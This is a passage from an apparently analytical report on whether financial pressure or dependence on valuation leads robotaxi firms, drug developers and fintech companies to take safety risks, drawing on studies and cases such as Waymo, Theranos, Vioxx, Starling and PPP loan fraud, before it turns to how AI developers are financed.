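NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that might drive into standing water (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). A month later, it recalled 3,871 that might enter closed construction zones at speed, and it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction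 Zones*, 2026). Waymo limited where its cars could go in both cases, a more cautious response than the one it gave the school district.

One federal inquiry into Tesla is an audit of the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA is examining how far Tesla relied on deciding that some safety standards didn't apply. NHTSA opened the audit on 3 September, the day the Cybercab entered service in Austin, and had not announced finding any violation. By mid-November, federal records showed eight Cybercab crashes, four of them in versions with controls and a human supervisor.

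Counting recalls would make Waymo look worse than it is. Its cars have driven more than 200 million driverless miles, so they have had far more chances to encounter a flooded road or a school bus. Tesla's cars may have similar faults that haven't shown up in 2 million miles.

### Does valuation or profit explain the difference?

Tesla's robotaxis probably crash somewhat more often than Waymo's, though there is little data. It is clearer that Tesla removed human supervision sooner and published less about its crashes and mileage. This fits the idea that companies take more risks when their valuation depends on autonomy, and it counts against the simpler idea that losses lead them to take risks. A shortage of cash doesn't explain either company's behaviour.

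But one of the two companies had to have the worse record, so the prediction had a 50% chance of being right by luck. Waymo also has more years of driverless experience, more kinds of sensor and different managers, any of which could explain the gap. The comparison also assumes that Waymo's managers think like Alphabet's shareholders. If the managers care mainly about Waymo's own $126 billion valuation, both companies depend on autonomy, and comparing them can't test the idea.

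Watching one company as its finances change would be more informative than comparing the two. Waymo has roughly 4,000 cars, reportedly plans to have 20,000, and is relying more on outside money. If it starts to remove precautions as investors gain influence, the cause is unlikely to be its sensors or a lack of experience. Tesla offers a test in the opposite direction, because its managers would have less reason to hurry once its robotaxis were earning a reliable profit.

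## Do small drug companies with one product take more risk than large ones?

There are far more drug developers to compare than robotaxi companies. They range from start-ups with one drug candidate and no products on the market to large companies with dozens of candidates and billions in profit. All of them have to put their drugs through the same sequence of trials.

### Why a company with one drug presses on

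An American company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Approval usually requires three phases of trials in people. Phase I typically involves fewer than 30 people and mainly tests whether the drug is safe. Phase II involves up to a few hundred patients and also tests whether the drug works. Phase III may involve several thousand. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) cites average costs of $15 million, $24 million and $86 million for the three phases, in year-2000 dollars.

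After each phase of clinical trials, the company decides whether to go on. A large company with disappointing phase I results can drop the drug and spend the money on another one. If a company with a single candidate drops it, the company may have to close, or start again on science its managers know less well.

Guedj and Scharfstein express this as a rule. Let p be the chance that phase II succeeds, X the value of success, I the cost of the trial, and A what the company could get for the drug if it stopped now. Shareholders want the company to continue if pX − I ≥ A. Managers gain an extra benefit, b, from keeping the project alive, such as their jobs and the value of their specialised knowledge, so they continue if pX − I + b ≥ A. Suppose X is $100 million, I is $24 million and A is $1 million. Shareholders would want to continue only if the chance of success were at least 25%. If b is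 $10 million, the managers would continue at 15%.

In this model, managers gamble with shareholders' money, rather than owners with lenders' money as in classic risk-shifting. Either way, patients in the trial take a drug that a more detached manager would have dropped.

### What happened to 235 cancer drugs

Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that listed companies took into phase I between 1990 and 2002. They classed a company as early-stage if its revenue was $30 million or less, and as short of cash if it held less than $30 million.

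| | Established companies | Early-stage, little cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that entered phase II within two years | 63 of 139 (45%) | 28 of 55 (51%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| Of those, drugs that entered phase III within three more years | 22 of 63 (35%) | 7 of 28 (25%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |

Early-stage companies moved 61% of their drugs into phase II, where these drugs did worse than those from established companies. Tumours shrank in about 6% of patients in the early-stage companies' trials, compared with 12% in the established companies' trials. Among drugs that reached phase II within two years, the FDA eventually approved 8.5% of those from early-stage companies and 28.6% of those from established companies.

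The early-stage companies with plenty of cash pressed on with weak drugs, while those with little cash behaved much like the established companies. One would expect the opposite if early-stage companies were gambling to avoid running out of money. Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation is that a company without cash has to persuade outsiders to fund phase II, and outsiders won't pay for a drug that looks bad. *Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation* also finds many cases of companies dropping drugs because they couldn't raise money. One of these companies, Marshall Edwards, gave up its cancer drug phenoxodiol in 2009.

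So a shortage of cash seems to affect drug companies differently than airlines and factories. An airline can spend extra cash on maintenance, while a biotech company can spend it on another trial in people. But Guedj and Scharfstein measured how promising the drugs were, not how carefully companies looked after their patients, and a company short of cash might still skimp on monitoring.

Guedj and Scharfstein found little evidence that small companies' drugs would be worth more if they succeeded, which might also have justified continuing with long shots. The early-stage companies' drugs were about as novel as the others, and adjusting for the size of the market made no difference. The few that reached the market sold less, averaging $12.7 million in their first year against $99.7 million for established companies' drugs, though the early-stage average covers only seven launches.

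Inexperience is a more serious rival explanation. Danzon and colleagues found a similar difference between small and large companies and attributed it to large companies learning how to run trials. But inexperience doesn't easily explain why early-stage companies with more cash chose worse than those with less.

The cash result is less certain for phase III than for phase II. When Guedj and Scharfstein tracked how quickly each drug advanced, instead of using fixed cut-offs, cash-rich start-ups still entered phase II at more than twice the rate of established companies. But by the same measure, drugs from cash-rich and cash-poor start-ups were about equally slow to reach phase III.

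Having a large partner didn't seem to restrain the start-ups either. More than 60% of their drugs were developed in alliances, usually with a big pharmaceutical company that paid for trials in return for rights to the drug. Those drugs moved into phase II about as often as the ones start-ups developed alone.

### Are small companies' results too good?

A manager can honestly continue with a weak drug. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) looked for signs of dishonesty using p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, and a company seeking approval needs significant results. If companies were manipulating their results to reach significance, p-values should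 cluster just below 5%.

Adda and colleagues collected 12,621 p-values from 4,977 trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American registry. They found no cluster of results just past the 5% significance line, although earlier researchers had found such clusters in academic journals in several fields. But in phase III trials by smaller companies, the number of results rose abruptly at the line and stayed high beyond it. This looks more like leaving out failures than nudging results over the line. There was no clear jump in phase III trials by the ten companies with the largest revenues, or in phase II trials by any sponsor.

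The share of significant results at companies also rose from 46% in phase II to 71% in phase III, while at universities and government agencies it stayed at 35%. The rise at companies could have an innocent explanation, because a company that takes only its best drugs into phase III should succeed more often there. Adda and colleagues call this selective continuation.

Suppose companies run 100 phase II trials and 40 give significant results. If they continue with 20 of those 40 drugs and only 10 of the other 60, and the drugs perform as they did in phase II, about 67% of the phase III results should be significant. A reported share of 70% would then be unsurprising. But if the companies continue with half of each group, only 40% should be significant, and a reported 70% would need some other explanation.

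Adda and colleagues read the phase II protocols and matched each trial to any later phase III trial of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how a drug's chance of moving on to phase III depended on its phase II result, then used that estimate to predict the share of significant results in phase III.

At the ten largest companies, the share rose by 21.9 percentage points from phase II to phase III. Selective continuation explains about 85% of that rise, and the rest could be chance. At smaller companies, the share rose by 25.8 points, and selective continuation explains only 29% of the rise. The smaller companies continued after weak phase II results more often than the largest ones did, like the start-ups Guedj and Scharfstein studied, but they reported more phase III successes than those results would predict.

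The unexplained 18.4 points aren't proof of manipulation. The method assumes that a drug's results look about as strong in phase III as in phase II, but phase III trials are usually larger and so more likely to detect a real effect. That would distort the comparison if smaller companies enlarged their trials by more than big ones did. "Smaller" here means every company outside the top ten, including many with several products on sale. Still, Adda and colleagues cite separate evidence that small sponsors comply less with the rules on reporting results, which makes it more plausible that they left some failures unreported. They suggest that a small company has more to gain from a good result and less reputation to lose.

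### How a change of analysis rescued a failed trial

Capricor Therapeutics, a small American company, is developing deramiocel, a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys the muscles of boys and young men. Its phase III trial had 106 participants. FDA's *BLA 125842 Deramiocel (CAP-1002)* (2026), a set of slides for an expert panel, describes how Capricor changed its statistical plan after collecting the data. Under the earlier plan, patients on the drug did 0.66 points better on a 42-point scale of arm function, with a p-value of 24%. After Capricor switched to percentage changes and altered other parts of the analysis, the p-value was 2.9%.

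In its defence, Capricor says it settled the new plan before anyone revealed which patients had received deramiocel (BioPharm International, 2026). FDA staff replied that people might have guessed, since about 42% of patients on the drug had hypersensitivity reactions, compared with 15% on the placebo.

In November 2026 the FDA rejected the drug for a second time and accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, 2026). Capricor disputes the FDA's account, and its chief executive says the agency described a letter that the company never received (Corbit, *A Letter That Never Arrived*, 2026). The shares fell 74% before the market opened (Griffith, *Capricor Shares Sink 74% After FDA Rejects Duchenne Cell Therapy*, 2026). Investors had presumably allowed for some chance of rejection, so at least three-quarters of Capricor's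 value probably came from this one drug.

### Do more patients get hurt?

Researchers know much less about harm to patients than about how trials turn out. *Association of Industry and Academic Sponsorship With Negative Phase 3 Oncology Trials* examined phase III cancer trials that failed. Only 28% of them followed a successful phase II trial, 42% had no phase II evidence, and nearly 14% went ahead after a phase II trial had failed. These proportions did not differ clearly between companies and academic sponsors.

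Four of the five industry failures the study singles out involved a drug that came from a small company. Small companies sometimes earn a payment when a drug enters phase III, which gives them a reason to push it forward. But five trials is a very small sample, and researchers disagree about whether licensed drugs do worse. *A Breath of Fresh Air (2009)* cites one study in which they succeeded more often and two in which they succeeded less often.

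On average, patients who took the experimental drugs in the failed trials did not die sooner than the comparison patients. Deaths were higher in a subset of the trials, but the researchers had picked that subset because its results leaned towards more deaths. The harm to most participants was probably an ineffective treatment and its side effects, which is a real harm to someone with cancer but a smaller one than an earlier death.

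### Theranos and a gap in the rules

Theranos, a Californian start-up, said it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Investors valued it at about $9 billion. It began testing customers at Walgreens pharmacies in 2013. According to a complaint American securities regulators filed in 2018, its own analyser performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests it offered. Theranos ran the rest on other companies' machines, some of which it had modified. It also told investors it would bring in more than $100 million in 2014, but its revenue that year was a little over $100,000.

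A company generally needs the FDA's permission to sell test kits to laboratories. For decades, though, the FDA mostly did not enforce this requirement for tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, and Theranos sent customers' blood to its own laboratories. A different agency inspects laboratories, but it does not approve each test before patients rely on it. Its inspectors visited Theranos's Californian laboratory in late 2015 and found problems that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". In Arizona, Theranos eventually voided or corrected about a tenth of the nearly 8 million results it had sold, according to the state's attorney general. The FDA issued a rule to close this gap in 2024, but a federal court struck it down the next year.

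Theranos raised more than $700 million between late 2013 and 2015, so a shortage of cash alone doesn't explain the risks it took with patients. It could have used the money to stop testing until the analyser worked. It continued, probably because stopping would have revealed that the technology behind its valuation didn't exist. A jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges involving patients. A second jury convicted the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding both investors and patients.

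### Jesse Gelsinger's death in a phase I trial

The FDA's control over sales can protect paying customers, like those Theranos harmed, but it doesn't protect people who volunteer for early trials. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disorder, which he controlled with diet and medicine. In September 1999 he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The trial was testing safety, so he could not expect to benefit. He died four days after the infusion.

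James Wilson, who led the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company called Genovo. He and the university both held shares in Genovo, which paid for part of the institute's research in return for rights to the institute's discoveries. The US government alleged that side effects in earlier patients should have ended the trial, that researchers had misrepresented clinical findings to regulators, and that participants had not been told about all the expected dangers when they gave consent. In 2005 the university and a children's hospital in Washington settled for a total of about $1 million without admitting wrongdoing.

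Money is only one possible motive here. Wilson denied that it had influenced him, and public grants paid for much of the work. A scientist who wants to be first to make gene therapy succeed has a reason to continue even if he owns no shares. In Guedj and Scharfstein's terms, b, the personal benefit of continuing, can be prestige as well as a job.

### Sarepta after three deaths

Sarepta Therapeutics sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. By June 2024, the FDA had fully approved Elevidys for patients aged four and over who could still walk. For those who couldn't, it had granted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early indicator while it runs another trial to confirm the benefit. Two young patients who couldn't walk later died of acute liver failure, according to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths*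 (2025).

On 16 July 2025 Sarepta announced a restructuring that paused most of its gene therapy programmes for another disease, limb-girdle muscular dystrophy (Global Genes). On 17 July the media revealed that a 51-year-old man in one of those programmes had also died. Sarepta told investors about the death on 18 July (Pharmaceutical Technology, *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*).

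According to the patient group PPMD (2025), Sarepta said it had reported the death to the FDA on time and that the man had received a different product at a different dose. But both products used the same virus to carry the gene, and the FDA suspected that treatments based on this virus had caused all three deaths. Families choosing Elevidys would have had good reason to want to know about the third death.

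The FDA halted the limb-girdle trials and asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first, saying it saw no new danger for patients who could walk, but agreed to a pause three days later (PPMD's *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S*, 2025). Within about a week the FDA let shipments resume for patients who could walk, but not for those who couldn't, according to CHKD's *FDA Lifts Hold on ELEVIDYS for Ambulatory Duchenne Patients* (2025). That decision partly supports Sarepta's medical argument, but not its handling of the news.

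Elevidys was already on sale, so Sarepta was protecting an existing product rather than racing to launch one. It had an obvious commercial reason to keep shipping the drug, but no known document shows that this reason determined its decision. A year later, with Elevidys sales falling and competitors emerging, Sarepta appointed a new chief executive (Fidler, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*, 2026).

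### Merck had plenty of other products

Merck made a profit of $6.8 billion in 2003, and its painkiller Vioxx accounted for only about 11% of its sales. A trial published in 2000 had found that 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. It kept selling Vioxx until September 2004, when another trial found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx as on a placebo. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it.

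In 2005 the journal that had published the first trial said the article had left out three heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. Merck replied that the heart attacks had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis. It later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits and another $950 million over its marketing. As part of the marketing settlement, it pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for a use the FDA had not yet approved.

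Merck was not short of cash, did not need Vioxx to survive and could pay for much of the harm it caused, yet it interpreted an alarming result in the way that suited its sales. This one case doesn't show that large companies are as risky as small ones, but a large company's mistake can reach far more people than a mistake by a small company such as Capricor, which gave its drug to 54 people in its largest trial.

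### How much danger the regulator removes

A drug company may risk its investors' money for years, but it has to produce evidence before it can expose the public to its drug, so it can't launch sooner by skipping a required trial. Requiring approval before sale therefore removes much of the incentive to skip tests, without anyone needing to check the company's finances.

Suppose a drug kills one in 500 people who take it, and 30 people take it in phase I, 200 in phase II and 1,500 in phase III. About three or four of them would die. If the company could sell the drug after phase I and 100,000 people took it, about 200 would die. If the trials expose the danger and the FDA refuses approval, requiring all three phases before sale prevents about 98% of those deaths.

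It works much less well for rare harms. If the drug kills one in 10,000 people, there is only a 16% chance that any of those 1,730 people would die from it, but about 10 of the 100,000 customers would. Trials for rare diseases are even smaller. With 54 people on a drug, as in Capricor's trial, a harm that affects one in 50 has about a one in three chance of not appearing.

Conter and Ion (2025) find that 20.8% of drugs that enter phase I win approval. Many of the others fail because they don't work or because the company runs out of money, so we can't tell from this figure how many dangerous drugs the FDA has stopped.

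The FDA can also relax its standard for approval. Before Capricor's first rejection, the agency had approved a series of Duchenne drugs on disputed evidence, according to BioCentury's *Capricor CRL breaks with FDA’s pattern of regulatory flexibility in DMD* (2025). Patients with a fatal disease and no good treatment may reasonably accept more uncertainty than others would. But flexibility also gives companies more reason to keep developing a weak drug, since a doubtful result might be enough for approval.

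Trial participants have other protections. The FDA can object before the first trial starts and stop a trial that becomes too dangerous, an ethics board has to approve the trial, and participants have to give informed consent. Most of these protections depend on what the researchers disclose, and those in the Gelsinger trial allegedly didn't disclose enough. A company with one drug still has a strong reason to start the next trial, interpret the last one generously and be slow to publish bad news. The registry limits this by making missing or altered results easier to notice. Marco Ottaviani, one of Adda's co-authors, told The Medicine Maker in *A Matter of Trust* that people can't take the integrity of trial data for granted but can rely on the discipline the registry imposes. His results suggest that this discipline is weaker for small companies.

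## Do financial technology start-ups break more rules than banks?

Financial technology ("fintech") start-ups offer banking, lending or insurance mainly through software. A drug company has to test its product before selling it, but a fintech start-up can sign up a million customers before anyone finds out whether its checks work. Safety in this industry means protecting customers' money, keeping out fraudsters, and checking identities and payments so that criminals can't easily launder money. When the checks fail, customers, taxpayers and victims of crime bear the losses. Investors in these start-ups are often paying for growth that hasn't yet produced a profit, and checks slow that growth.

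### When sign-ups outrun the checks

Starling and Monzo are British banks without branches, whose customers open accounts on their phones. Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, and Monzo from 600,000 in 2018 to 5.8 million in 2022. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, fined Starling £29 million in 2024 and Monzo £21 million in 2025 because their controls had not kept up with this growth.

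Software can open an account at almost no cost, but many checks end with a person reviewing an alert. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling reports that the bank's software raised 795,712 alerts when Starling went back over nearly 4 million past payments. At ten minutes each, reviewing those alerts would occupy about 75 people for a year.

Automation also repeats a mistake for every customer. From July 2017 to January 2023, a wrong setting caused Starling to check its customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the British sanctions list. Starling discovered this when a review found that the system had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. At least one person under sanctions had opened an account.

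Monzo asked new customers for little information so that they could join faster, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *AML Update* (2025). Some applicants gave their address as Buckingham Palace or 10 Downing Street, RTÉ reported.

The FCA barred Monzo and Starling from accepting high-risk customers while they improved their controls, and both broke the restriction. The FCA found that Monzo signed up more than 34,000 such customers and Starling 49,183. Consultants told Starling that its financial crime team had lacked staff and experience. The engineers who had to change the software didn't know the restriction existed, and some reports to managers covered how to get it reduced or removed.

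The FCA estimated that Starling earned £900,000 from the customers it shouldn't have accepted, about a thirtieth of the fine. So that income was a poor reason to break the rule, although Starling may also have saved money by keeping the team small.

### Suspicious loans during the pandemic

Fines can't show whether start-ups break more rules than banks, because regulators choose whom to investigate. The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) allows a fairer comparison. The program provided about $790 billion in loans to small businesses in 2020 and 2021, and the US government forgave the loans if the money was spent on wages and other approved costs. Private lenders handled the applications for a fee, while the government bore any losses. Online lenders' share of the loans rose from 1.4% in the first week to over 70% by the end of April 2021.

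Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched 10.7 million of these loans for four warning signs.

| Warning sign | What triggered it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No valid registration | The company was missing from official registers, had dissolved, or had registered too late to qualify | A name that is hard to match |
| Shared address | More than one first loan, or more than one repeat loan, went to the same home | Two businesses in one household |
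| High pay | The loan implied pay above three times the local average for the industry | An unusually successful owner |
| Conflicting jobs | The business claimed at least three more jobs when applying for disaster aid | A mistake on one of the forms |

At least one sign of possible fraud appeared in 31.4% of online lenders' loans and 11.6% of traditional lenders' loans. Two or more signs appeared in 5.0% of online lenders' loans and 0.6% of traditional lenders' loans. *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, an article from the researchers' business school, Texas McCombs, reports that after revising their data and methods, they found at least one sign in 23% of online lenders' loans and 12% of loans from all lenders combined.

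A business could borrow two and a half months' pay, with wages capped at $100,000 a year, so someone working alone could get at most $20,833. Implied pay could exceed $100,000 only if a business added costs such as staff insurance, which took more paperwork. Among online lenders' loans, the warning signs became more common as implied pay approached $100,000, then fell sharply just above it. Honest mistakes should have been spread fairly evenly, so the simplest explanation is that people who invented a business also invented the salary that would get them the largest loan.

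Online lenders didn't seem to learn from experience either. In the 2021 draft, about 10% of loans from both online and traditional lenders looked suspicious at the start of the programme, but by the end close to 40% of online lenders' loans did. Traditional lenders were slightly less likely to lend again to a borrower whose first loan had a warning sign, but online lenders were not. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* by Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) still reports that suspicious online lending in 2021 was four times its initial level.

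### Different customers or weaker checks?

The economist Jeff Dominitz wrote the main reply, *Using Metrics of Potential Misreporting to Assess the Extent of PPP Fraud* (2022), with funding from Blueacorn, a company that found borrowers for two of the lenders with the most warning signs. Griffin also has a commercial interest, as he owns a firm that investigates financial fraud. Dominitz argued that the warning signs disproportionately flag one-person businesses run from home. Of the businesses that borrowed through Blueacorn's lenders, 99.8% reported a single job, compared with about 35% at traditional lenders. Dominitz also pointed out that nobody had tested how many flagged loans were fraudulent.

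The last objection is right, so the totals are uncertain. Griffin (2022) told Congress in *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* that online lenders' loans were 6.52 times as likely to be fraudulent, but the warning signs are not enough evidence for such a precise claim about fraud.

Differences between customers also explain part of the gap. In places and industries where the high-pay sign was possible, it appeared in 47.8% of online loans and 10.2% of traditional ones, a difference of 37.6 percentage points. After Griffin and colleagues adjusted for location, industry, type of business, loan size and number of jobs, the difference was 9.4 points. By that estimate, the kinds of loans these lenders made explain three-quarters of the gap. But adjusting for loan size probably also removes some real fraud, because a person who invents a $100,000 salary both gets a larger loan and triggers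 the sign. For each of the four signs, the adjusted rate at online lenders was still roughly 1.6 to 2.2 times the traditional rate.

Some of the loans were never paid out. Capital Plus, one of Blueacorn's two lenders, said it had declined more than 20% of the loans that the government listed as approved or funded, according to Financial Advisor's *Fintechs Found To Be Much More Likely To OK Suspicious PPP Loans*. In the 2021 draft, 51.7% of Capital Plus's loans had a warning sign. Even if it declined 20% of its loans and all of those had a warning sign, about 40% of the rest would still have had one.

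Online lenders also reached people banks neglected. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2022) found that online lenders made 17.4% of first loans up to February 2021 but 53.6% of those to Black-owned businesses. One lending platform sent applications to banks and online lenders almost at random. The banks were 12% less likely to lend to Black-owned businesses than to similar businesses, while the online lenders were equally likely to lend to both. So some of the banks' apparent caution was probably discrimination. The paper found that differences in fraud rates didn't explain the racial gap, though its data stop before the worst months for suspicious lending.

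The differences among online lenders are harder to explain by who their customers were. Square, which processes card payments for small merchants, and Intuit, which sells accounting software, had some of the lowest rates of any lender. Like Blueacorn, both worked online and served many tiny businesses. But they already knew many of their borrowers from handling their payments or accounts, and they had other products to protect.

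The fees rewarded lenders for making more loans. In 2021 a lender received $2,500 for a $20,833 loan. If it checked the application and refused the loan, it gave up the fee without avoiding any loss, because the government would have borne that loss. Griffin and colleagues estimate that Capital Plus, which had reported 28 employees before the boom, earned $926 million in fees on 380,377 loans, or about $2,400 a loan. It may have shared some of the fees with partners.

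The Cato Institute's *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure?* blames the government, which guaranteed every loan in full and told lenders that a minimal review could be enough. That helps explain why there was so much fraud, but not why it varied between lenders, since Square and the high-street banks lent under the same rules. Each lender could decide how strict its checks were, and a company with no other business to protect had little reason to be strict.

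Fraudsters then sought out the lenders with the weakest checks. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, found signs that fraud spread through social connections, with connected areas often using the same online lenders. A lender with slightly weaker checks than its competitors could therefore end up with many more suspicious loans.

Few of these lenders were capability-dependent, and several were extremely profitable during the programme. The study is therefore good evidence that some online lenders were careless, but weak evidence that losses or an ambitious valuation caused the carelessness.

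### Banks with less to lose

Intuit's business was much more valuable than Capital Plus's, so it had more to lose from a scandal. Keeley had tested the same idea on American banks, and his study is still the main direct evidence that franchise value makes a company careful. He wanted to know why banks got into serious trouble in the early 1980s, after about fifty years of government deposit insurance.

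Deposit insurance charged every bank the same rate regardless of risk, so a bank could gamble with insured deposits without paying more. Keeley argued that banks held back at first because they had too much to lose. American law limited where banks could open branches and who could compete with them, which made a banking licence (a "charter") very profitable. As states relaxed these limits, charters lost value and banks became more tempted to gamble.

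In an earlier version of the paper, Keeley used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He estimated the value of a bank's charter by comparing the market value of its assets with their value in its accounts. Banks with more valuable charters held more capital. They also paid lower interest rates to large depositors whose money was not fully insured, which suggests that these depositors thought the banks were less likely to fail.

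Keeley's result on capital comes partly from how he measured it. He used market value, so a high share price raised both his estimate of the charter's value and his measure of capital. The evidence from borrowing costs is more persuasive, since large depositors had their own money at stake. Later studies of charter value and risk have given mixed results.

Keeley studied the risk that a bank would fail, not the risk that it would ignore money laundering. His argument also applies to old banks as well as new ones. If start-ups take away old banks' easy profits, those banks have less to lose and may become less careful too.

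### Zenefits and Synapse

Zenefits, a Californian start-up, gave small companies free personnel software and earned commission by selling them health insurance. Investors put $500 million into the company in 2015, valuing it at $4.5 billion. California required new insurance brokers to spend 52 hours on an online course. Parker Conrad, the chief executive, created a program that kept the course's clock running while trainees did something else, and employees shared it. Zenefits also let unlicensed staff sell insurance in several states.

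A shortage of money can't explain the program, because Zenefits had hundreds of millions of dollars and the course took little more than a week. The program let new staff start selling sooner, at a company whose valuation depended on very fast growth.

Synapse's failure did more direct harm. Synapse connected financial apps to banks and kept records of how much money each app's customers had. It cut about 40% of its staff in October 2023 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. The next month, more than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million. The court-appointed trustee found that the banks held $65 million to $96 million less than customers were owed, and Synapse's records were too muddled to show where the missing money had gone. Government deposit insurance didn't help, because it pays out when a bank fails and Synapse wasn't a bank.

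Synapse was short of cash, so its collapse looks more like the cases of airlines and factories that cut back when money was tight. But its records may have been wrong for years before the money ran out, and if so, the shortage exposed the problem rather than causing it.

### Wells Fargo and TD Bank

Two large, profitable banks have done much more damage. Wells Fargo managers set sales targets that many employees could not meet honestly, so employees opened accounts in customers' names without permission. In 2017 the bank identified up to 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts. It paid $185 million to regulators in 2016 and another $3 billion in 2020.

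Wells Fargo made about $22 billion in profit in 2016 and didn't depend on a capability it had yet to deliver. But it had promoted its shares by telling investors how many products it sold to each household. Its sales targets supported that story, much as a launch date supports a start-up's valuation. Its conduct resembles that of the companies in Caskey and Ozel's study that strained to meet analysts' forecasts.

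TD Bank's American business pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and failing to run proper checks, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors found that between 2018 and 2024 it had left 92% of its transactions by volume, worth $18.3 trillion, without automated monitoring. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Managers had followed what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets, including the one for money-laundering controls, weren't supposed to rise from year to year, even as profits and risks grew.

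TD's controls fell behind its business, as Starling's did, but unlike a struggling company, TD could easily have paid for better monitoring.

### Can anyone compare the rates?

Dividing offences by customers gives misleading answers. Wells Fargo's 3.5 million suspect accounts were 2.1% of the 165 million it reviewed. The 49,183 customers Starling accepted against the rules equalled about 1.4% of its customers in 2023. But Wells Fargo deceived the people whose names it used, whereas Starling accepted high-risk customers, many of whom may have done nothing wrong.

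Regulators also look at start-ups and banks differently. The FCA reviewed six digital banks in 2021 after a government assessment warned that their quick sign-up might attract criminals, and its concerns about Starling came from that review. Monzo's fine was the FCA's tenth in four years against a bank for weak financial crime controls, and the others included a £108 million fine for Santander's British bank. The FCA finished Starling's case in 14 months, while the cases it closed in 2023/24 took an average of 42 months, so a count of recent fines could cover more recent offences at some banks than at others.

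In the United States, the records may instead make start-ups look better than banks. Large banks have government examiners working with them all year, while a company like Synapse has no bank examiner of its own, so its problems can stay hidden until it fails. But close supervision doesn't guarantee a complete record. Wells Fargo's staff opened false accounts for more than a decade while examiners were watching the bank.

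The pandemic loans avoid much of this problem, because the government published every lender's loans and Griffin and colleagues applied the same tests to all of them. This evidence is narrower than the section's question. Online lenders made more suspicious loans on average, but the gap came from companies with little other business. Established online lenders did as well as banks or better.

### What happened after they made money

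If losses caused the misconduct, it should have eased once the start-ups made a profit. Starling reported its first monthly profit in October 2020, before the FCA imposed the restriction that it later broke. In the year to March 2023, when it was still accepting customers in breach of that restriction, it made £195 million before tax. The number of these customers it accepted fell sharply only after it introduced daily checks in 2023, and it had its first month without a breach in April 2024.

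Monzo, by contrast, stopped breaking its restriction while it was still losing money. The FCA dates the breaches to between August 2020 and June 2022, and Monzo didn't make an annual profit until the year to March 2024. The restriction lasted until February 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial crime controls in the spotlight* (2025).

A licence alone did not make either bank careful, since both had one throughout. But it let the FCA order outside reviews and restrict which customers the banks accepted, and their controls improved under that pressure. Zenefits also reformed while it was losing money. Conrad resigned in February 2016, the new managers reported the violations to regulators, and California suspended half of a $7 million fine because of their reforms. Meanwhile, investors had accepted a cut in the company's valuation to $2 billion.

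Profit did even less to restrain the pandemic lenders. Cross River, a small New Jersey bank that made loans for online partners, saw its annual profit rise from $34 million to $156 million in the year to March 2021, while its share of suspicious loans also rose. But Congress had made the loan programme temporary, so lenders had little future fee income from it to protect.

Kabbage, another online lender, may be an exception. Its rate of suspicious loans was high in 2020 and lower in 2021, after American Express had bought it. But it was also making fewer loans by then, so the new owner's caution may not be the reason.

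## How are the leading AI developers financed, and what must they deliver?

Unlike most of the online lenders with the weakest checks, most companies building the most powerful AI models depend on a capability they have yet to deliver. They are also spending far more money than those lenders did. Their accounts need careful reading. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a net loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026, but its operations brought in more cash than they used.

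### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $38.5 billion. Much of the net loss came from a non-cash charge, so the operating loss is a better guide to what the business cost to run.

OpenAI's revenue has since grown quickly, but its losses have also grown in dollar terms. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that revenue rose almost 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $10 billion, while the adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI's spending per dollar of revenue fell from about $2.50 to $2.09 over the same period.

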